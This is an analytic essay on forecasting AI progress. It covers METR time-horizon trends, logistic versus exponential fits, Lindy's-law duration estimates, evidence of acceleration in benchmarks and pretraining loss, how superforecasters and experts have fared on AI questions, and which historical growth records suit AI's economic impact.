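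A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates at the time for the models released just before and after the inflection date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, which puts the fitted curve's ceiling at roughly 200 minutes. Seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had already published a higher estimate, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, though its interval was wide enough to include 200. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, more than three times the ceiling. Some of the difference comes from METR's revised task suite, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about 5 hours, just below the bottom of the Opus 4.6 interval.

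Ge and colleagues also proposed a less simple model, which these readings damage less. They treated ability as a product:

horizon = base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

Each factor, apart from constants, follows its own S-curve. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem in text before answering, which OpenAI introduced in its o1 model in September 2024. The paper proves that a product of S-curves with staggered inflection points keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last curve bends, much as successive engine types kept the airspeed record climbing. In its fit, base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability would reach its own in June 2026. The fit's projections match METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off.

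So far, evidence from after July is against a plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's next round of measurements, which used far longer tasks than the old suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

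That does not refute the product model, because Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrived. But anyone can make the model fit continued growth by adding another S-curve. To make it testable, they would have to say beforehand what counts as a breakthrough and how often to expect one. They did not set out to do this, and they describe their model as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast. They are still right that anyone who extends METR's line is betting that breakthroughs will keep coming.

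### Why early data can't show the ceiling

The formula for a logistic curve is:

h(t) = C ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − T)))

C is the ceiling, T is the date of the inflection point and k is the early growth rate. Long before T, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and the formula reduces to:

h(t) ≈ (C × e^(−kT)) × e^(kt)

Well before its inflection point, a logistic curve with ceiling C, growth rate k and inflection time T is nearly exponential. Early data can therefore determine k and the starting level, C × e^(−kT), but not C and T separately. A ceiling ten times higher gives nearly the same early curve if the inflection point comes ln(10) ÷ k later. For a time horizon that doubles every four months, that delay is about 13 months.

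The table shows three curves with the same early growth, starting from a one-hour horizon.

| Months | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.7 | 13.8 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 32 | 256 | 204 | 72 |

After 16 months, the curve with a ceiling of 100 hours is only 14% below the curve with none. That gap is small compared with METR's uncertainty at a similar level, where its interval for Opus 4.6 ran from less than half the estimate to more than five times it. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because, with data from the left side only, small differences lead to very different ceilings. For the same reason, an excellent exponential fit is no evidence that the ceiling is far off.

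A rough estimate of the ceiling from evidence outside the curve, perhaps from limits on computing power, would be enough to date the bend. A tenfold change in the ceiling moves the bend by only 13 months, so an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would give the date to within about a year.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to Ge and colleagues in May 2026. He argued that critics who can't say what will bend the trend should fall back on Lindy's law and expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

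A trend that is t years old will last at least s more years only if the share of its life that has already passed is at most t ÷ (t + s). If that share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, as in the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's well-known version of the argument, then the chance that the trend lasts at least s more years is also t ÷ (t + s).

Alexander dated the trend from 2019, the usual start date for the era of scaling up models. With t = 7, the trend has a 7 ÷ 9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years. That leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner, as Alexander says.

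Alexander also says to expect another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median under this formula, so the trend has an even chance of lasting longer. The average is infinite, because the chance of lasting s more years falls so slowly as s grows that extremely long trends dominate it. A forecaster should therefore quote the median or a probability.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander writes that the clock should start when the trend last changed shape, and by most measures AI progress changed pace in 2024.

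| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first GPT model, which Alexander dates to 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Start of the scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| The speed-up of 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

The rows concern different trends. If the horizon went back to doubling every seven months, the 2024 trend would be over but the 2019 trend would be intact. A trend also counts as ended if it speeds up, so even the 50% is a reasonable starting point for the chance that the recent pace will change in either direction, not the chance of a plateau.

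According to Alexander, forecasters who study AI's inputs instead of relying on the rule think companies can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years by building data centers.

### Evidence that progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the 2024 speed-up was real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of ability, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. They judged each curve mainly on how well it predicted the scores of models released in the six months after its data ended, which guards against favoring flexible curves that fit the past well but forecast badly.

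Growth had sped up on three measures: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Two straight lines fit all three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the growth rate is uncertain. The two-line fit implies a single change of pace, so it does not support a forecast of ever-faster growth.

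Progress on the fourth measure, an unusual set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, had not sped up. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies don't train for. The other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, so the speed-up may be narrower than the headline claim. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024 on the ECI, where growth became 90% faster, and to October 2024 on METR's horizon, where it became 40% faster.

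A later speed-up is more contentious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists METR's main conclusions, which are that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

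A rival interpretation relies only on public scores. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have been later in applying large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If so, Anthropic has moved to a faster but steady pace, which is not yet a sign of AI improving itself.

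OpenAI has since published data on pretraining that complicate this account. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots this loss for 13 OpenAI models, tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.

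The ratio is so large partly because the earlier progress was so slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an ordinary explanation for the faster gains that followed: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. If the recent gains are spread over the whole period since 2022, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the old rate instead of seven times. Measurement problems may also play a part, because OpenAI held back only a small amount of text for the test and some of its models divide text into units differently.

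If the burst is a catch-up, it should fade once OpenAI has used up its backlog, but if AI is now speeding up the research itself, the burst should continue. Ten months of data aren't enough to tell which is happening, and the duration rule gives a pace this new only a 29% chance of lasting two more years.

The burst has not appeared in the other measures either. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers noted in December that the loss data break their trend while the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, do not. Their tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Models with similar loss have differed in ability before. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining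 loss but scored 127 and 149 on the ECI.

### What could sustain or bend each trend

Reinforcement learning probably drove most of the rise in time horizons since 2024, and part of that boost can happen only once. Suppose a company uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning, and increases that amount tenfold each year while its total computing power triples. The share would reach 37% after three years and 100% during the fourth, after which reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January update, uses this reasoning to forecast that growth in time horizons will slow from about 10× a year toward the earlier 3× in 2026 or 2027. That would bend the trend, but at 3× a year the horizon would still grow 27-fold in three years.

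Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer. METR's November tests included work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore continue while ability in less checkable work lags far behind, so forecasters need to specify which kind of work they mean.

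Pretraining depends on computing power, better methods and better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each combination of public data sets and public model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9× a year. The test is small and leaves out companies' private methods, but it suggests that the trend depends heavily on companies continuing to find or make better training text.

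AI's contribution to AI research is the one mechanism that could make growth keep accelerating. Estimates of its size are rough. In July 2026, METR (2026) gathered companies' and researchers' own estimates of their productivity gains, which ranged from about 2× to 4×, and advised great caution about them. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had increased the code its staff merged eightfold, but lines of code are a poor guide to research progress. Faster coding also helps less when experiments must wait for chips. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic found neither this bottleneck nor strongly diminishing returns. That makes this reason for expecting continued fast growth stronger than it was a year earlier.

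Companies may also bend the trend on purpose. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss data to propose that companies set common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and use the wait to find better training methods. Under such an agreement, pretraining loss could flatten while time horizons kept rising, and a forecaster who mistook the flat line for a technical ceiling would be wrong about both loss and time horizons.

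## How have forecasters who leaned on base rates fared on AI?

Superforecasters usually start from base rates, and they have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. They are people who have consistently been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments. Most qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Since 2021, researchers have collected forecasts of AI progress by specific dates, studying superforecasters most closely, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened.

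### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

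| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both. Raising their forecasts for every technology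 would have made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still showed no sign of beating trend extrapolation.

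The tournament can't show that base rates caused the misses on AI. The superforecasters may have known less about the subject, and even the domain experts gave the outcomes a probability of only about one in four.

Other contests produced the same pattern. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, while Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low. An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, also found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores. But they overestimated growth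 in computing power and in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, so no single correction would have suited all forecasts of AI progress.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The AI Digest, a website about AI, asked its readers at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. The 421 people who answered expected a great deal from AI. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

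| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
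| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some respondents argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend in scores. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. Some respondents forecast scores near 90%, relying on the base rate that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb steeply.

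The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24% while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low before that and about 10% too high afterwards, so people overreacted slightly to a single jump. The average of the two happened to be right.

Revenue was the largest miss. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

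Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the answer, but for revenue only 58% did. So these enthusiasts were somewhat underconfident about the benchmark and badly overconfident about revenue.

### The expert panel and Todd's scoring

The largest recent record comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public every month since mid-2025. Its 339 experts include prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Computer scientists and economists gave much the same forecasts.

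The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later scored its forecasts along with his own. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

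| Measure | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro: hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
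| Annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030. But a reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, chance alone gives a score a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The question also counted the best score by any model, and the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Forecasters should have allowed for that, though, and a later score of 53% is too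 high for luck to explain.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting time horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026, and the panel forecast 3.4 hours by December. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which is close to the average pace since 2019 and much slower than the pace since 2023. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

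### Shrinkage in practice

Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. The first is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of 2024 would continue or fall back to the older pace, so he often forecast a pace halfway between. This is shrinkage with a B of about .5, with the older trend as the group average and the recent pace as the extreme result.

A halfway forecast was reasonable at the time, because the faster pace was about a year old and Lindy's law gives a one-year-old trend a 40% chance (1 ÷ 2.5) of lasting another 18 months. But the compromise would miss by about 40% or more whichever trend held. If a quantity might grow 3.6-fold or 7-fold a year, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 5-fold. After 18 months, the quantity would have grown 7-fold on the slow trend, 18-fold on the fast one and 11-fold on the compromise. A forecaster in this position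 does better to publish both outcomes with a probability for each, and to update the probabilities as new results arrive. Todd says that he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

Todd's second mistake was to think about benchmark scores in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of solving a problem. On FrontierMath, models' scores rose in a year from 2%, or odds of about 1 to 49, to 40.7%, or odds of about 34 to 49. If the odds had kept rising at that rate, the score would have been about 90% in September 2026. Extending the trend in percentage points would have given about 70%. The actual score was 94%.

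That extrapolation depends on where it starts. If it starts a month later, from o3's 24%, the odds rise only 2.2-fold by the end of 2025, and extending that rate gives 55% for September 2026. A one-month difference in the starting date could therefore have made a two-point extrapolation on this benchmark either nearly right or far too low.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment by now, so they did not underestimate it in every respect.

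### The question about famous mathematics problems

The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd describes, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an unsolved problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each. In September 2026, about 28 years before the median estimate, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

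LEAP had asked its panel a similar question in August and September 2025. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those with low forecasts argued from base rates, noting that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years and that several had been open for more than a century. Most of those with high forecasts did not discuss base rates, or said that AI changes the situation.

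The base rate of one solution in 25 years is less pessimistic than it may sound, since it implies about a 19% chance of another by the end of 2030, nearly the panel's figure. But that is the chance of a solution by anyone, and it comes from a record of human mathematicians working without capable AI. The forecast went wrong because the reference class contained no cases like the one in question. A forecaster could have seen this in advance, but choosing a number to replace the base rate would have been much harder.

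One superforecaster came closer by putting weight on specific evidence. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who works on LEAP, estimates that these problems have been open for about 100 years on average, which suggests a slower rate of progress than one solution in 25 years. He still gave a 40% chance for 2030, twice the panel's median. He was influenced most by a statement from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at the beginning of 2025 that the company might solve one within a year and a half. Mayland's forecast therefore depended partly on how seriously he took Hassabis. A rival company produced a solution about two months after that deadline.

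Mayland's forecast of only 2% for 2027 may well count as a success. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only once it has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so a solution had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. The award for the one problem mathematicians had already solved came seven years after publication. The panel's low forecasts for 2027 will therefore score well although AI solved a problem in 2026, and even the 2030 question may resolve "no". A grade based on that question alone would reflect the prize rules more than mathematics.

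### Does a correct bullish forecast show good judgment?

Some people did predict most of this, but that may not make them reliable about what comes next. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue from a formal model that a correct prediction of an extreme event may indicate poor forecasting ability. They find consistent results in two laboratory experiments and in professionals' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Denrell's (2013) summary in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, people whose predictions were closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, while those who became famous for one or two contrarian successes were wrong more often than not.

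NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals predict extreme events more often, so they also make more of the correct extreme predictions. Suppose a crash happens in 5% of quarters. Careful forecasters predict 20% of crashes and give a false alarm in 1% of ordinary quarters, while overreactors predict 60% of crashes and give a false alarm in 30% of ordinary quarters. If the two types are equally common, 75% of the people who correctly predict a given crash are overreactors. Yet overreactors are wrong in about 30% of all quarters, compared with about 5% for careful forecasters.

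The argument fits some AI forecasts better than others. It depends on extreme events being rare, so that people who overreact raise many false alarms in ordinary times. Fast progress on AI benchmarks has been the usual result since 2021, so a forecaster who expected it every time would have had few false alarms on those questions. For revenue, which grew far faster in 2025 than any precedent suggested, one correct extreme forecast is weaker evidence of skill.

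Epoch AI notes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks are closely correlated, perhaps because they all measure one underlying ability. This correlation affects how strongly the 2022 tournament results favor the domain experts over the superforecasters. The experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the likelihood ratio in favor of the experts' view of AI would be the product of those four ratios, or about 65, and a reader who began with no preference should be 98% sure that the experts had the better view. If all four outcomes came from a single surge in ability, the ratio is closer to 3, and the reader should be about 74% sure. The right figure is between the two, and the correlation is strong enough to keep it well below 98%.

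Later contests add evidence because they cover different years. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in 2021–2023, in the 2022 tournament and again in 2025–2026. These errors are related, since the forecasters in each contest may have distrusted fast trends for the same reason. But there are signs that superforecasters have learned from repeatedly erring in the same direction. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, they had raised their rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 by 0.39 points since the previous summer on a ten-point scale of technological importance, about twice the experts' increase of 0.20. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

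Bullish forecasters have done less well in direct comparisons than the benchmark record suggests. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the gap could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks, including those from AI. People's opinions about the next few decades have so far been a poor guide to how well they forecast the next year or two, and the reverse is probably true as well.

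Bullish forecasters also missed, sometimes by a lot. Todd's median for 2026 revenue was $225 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $131 billion by the end of October. Epoch AI's analyst expected FrontierMath scores to end 2025 clearly above 50% and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast, but the actual figure was 40.7%. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, quotes Elon Musk's December 2024 view that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the loudest public predictions, had counted one hit and four misses by September 2026. The misses included Musk's prediction and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for being loud are a poor sample, but many of the claims that reach the public are also loud ones.

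Todd suggests correcting company leaders' forecasts for delay, since what they said would happen in six months usually happened in six to 18. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers considered extreme, was one of the more accurate forecasts. Its own team estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. It underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was around $65 billion. A forecaster using these sources should adjust each one according to its record, pushing back company leaders' dates and raising superforecasters' benchmark forecasts, rather than choosing one camp to believe.

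Questions about AI in the physical world will give a more independent test, because benchmark scores do not settle them. LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide in 2027, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. The median expert forecast 7.3%, which requires the share to triple every year. Mayland forecast 2.2%, which requires it to double every year. He expects AI's abilities to grow faster than companies can put them to use, because cars need factories and each city has its own rules. If the share is near 2% at the end of 2027, superforecasters will have underestimated what AI can do but been about right on how fast it spreads.

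## Which history should AI's effect on the economy be compared with?

Driverless cars may spread slowly even while AI's abilities grow quickly, and the same could happen across the whole economy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that economists and AI researchers expect AI to add from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Growth here means the yearly rise in GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces), adjusted for inflation.

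Much of the disagreement about AI's effect on the economy comes from the choice of reference class. GDP per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, but growth has sped up over human history as a whole. The economist Basil Halperin concludes in *Macrohistory in Six Facts* that expectations about future growth depend on which of these two records a person takes as the prior.

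### Steady growth and earlier inventions

Halperin points out that US growth stayed on the same 2% trend through the arrival of running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web. If none of those five inventions raised the long-run rate, Laplace's rule gives a (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 14%, chance that the next one will. This figure is rough because Halperin picked the five as examples, and it doesn't show how large a rise would be.

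Growth may have stayed at 2% only because new inventions kept arriving, since the boost from each one fades once everybody has adopted it. AI could therefore be very important and still leave growth unchanged. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes a similar comparison, and counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

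An invention that many industries use can also raise growth temporarily. US productivity, or output per hour of work, grew about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s. It then grew about 3% a year for a decade as companies adopted computers and the internet, before slowing again. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) describes the gains from computing as much faster and larger than those from early steam power, and suggests that AI's gains may arrive sooner than those of earlier technologies. A forecaster who compares AI with computing would expect it to add one or two percentage points to annual growth for about a decade.

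### The whole human record

In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson divided two million years of world output into "growth modes". The economy doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode and every 909 years in the farming mode, and the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. The world economy grows more slowly than that because, in Hanson's model, it is still a mixture of farming and industry. Growth was about 250 times as fast in the farming mode as in the hunting mode, and it is about 140 times as fast in the industrial mode as in the farming mode. If a new mode brought a similar jump, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days.

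This extrapolation rests on only two transitions, and nobody kept records of output during the first. Critics add that a model with three curves has many adjustable numbers, so it can easily fit a few uncertain data points. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats growth modes as the main alternative to gradual acceleration, and says that growth before industrialization was probably quite chaotic.

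David Roodman's 2020 model, written for Open Philanthropy, replaces the modes with one rule, in which a larger world economy grows faster. Leaving out the random shocks, it is roughly:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here s is a constant and Y is gross world product, which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) defines as world population times average income. If B is 0, the economy grows at a steady rate. If B is above 0, growth speeds up until output becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate) years. With B at 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate, and growth at 3%, that takes 67 years. Roodman fitted the model to data going back to 10,000 BC and got a median date of 2047 for infinite output.

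Output can't become infinite, so something would have to interrupt the pattern first. The economy has also already fallen behind the curve. With a date of 2047 and B at 0.5, growth in 2020 should have been about 7%, more than twice its usual pace.

Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that the forecast depends on the estimation method. If a forecaster estimates the key parameter from more recent data, the model may no longer predict this kind of runaway growth. Garfinkel also argued that the model probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before the modern era. A comment on his post points out that any curve, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, fits the data once random error is allowed for, so a forecaster has to check whether the errors look random. If growth stays below the curve for decades, they don't look random.

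Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy explains both the long acceleration and the steady 2%. For most of history, more output supported more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. This feedback made growth speed up. In the late nineteenth century, families in rich countries began to have fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth settled at a steady rate. If AI can replace workers and researchers, extra output can be used to build more AI, which could restart the feedback.

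Davidson concluded that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls Davidson's report useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods. Still, Davidson's explanation makes the choice of reference class less arbitrary. Forecasters should give weight to the long record if they expect AI to restore the feedback, and otherwise use the past 150 years.

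### How strong a precedent is the Industrial Revolution?

People who expect explosive growth often cite the Industrial Revolution as proof that growth can jump. Matt Clancy (2026) sets out their argument in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* before criticizing it. UK GDP per person grew about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times as fast. They argue that someone in the 1700s would have found a forecast of this increase incredible, so people today shouldn't rule out another tenfold rise in the growth rate.

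Clancy replies that single years of growth at ten times the average were relatively common at the start of the Industrial Revolution and are much rarer now. Ten times the average of that time, 0.07%, is only 0.7%, which an ordinary good harvest could bring. If, for illustration, yearly growth then had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, about 45% of years would have beaten 0.7%. Ten times today's 2% average is 20%, which is nine standard deviations above the average if yearly growth now has a standard deviation of 2 points.

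Clancy therefore measures the British acceleration in standard deviations of year-to-year growth and applies the same measure to today's leading economies, which gives growth of about 2.8% a year. The table compares this with two simpler ways of applying the British change to a starting rate of 2%.

| How to measure the change | Change in Britain | Equivalent growth today |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 15 times as fast | 29% |
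| Percentage points | 0.95 points faster | 2.95% |
| Standard deviations of yearly growth | Clancy's method | 2.8% |

Measuring in standard deviations gives nearly the same answer as adding percentage points, and about a tenth of the answer from the ratio. There is good reason to distrust the ratio, because Britain's income per person rose by only about a third in the four centuries to 1652. If the estimate at either end is wrong by 20%, the annual growth rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.12% and the ratio anywhere from about 9 to 42, but the change in percentage points would be almost the same.

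But the standard deviation has its own problem, because in 1600 growth varied from year to year mostly with harvests, disease and war, which had little to do with how fast people invented things. If governments learned to prevent recessions and the variation in yearly growth halved, Clancy's method would shrink an equivalent acceleration from 0.8 points to 0.4, even though technology had not changed. The method measures how unusual the new growth rate would have looked next to ordinary good and bad years. That is a fair reply to someone who argues only that skeptics in the 1700s would have been equally incredulous, but it doesn't estimate what a new technology can do.

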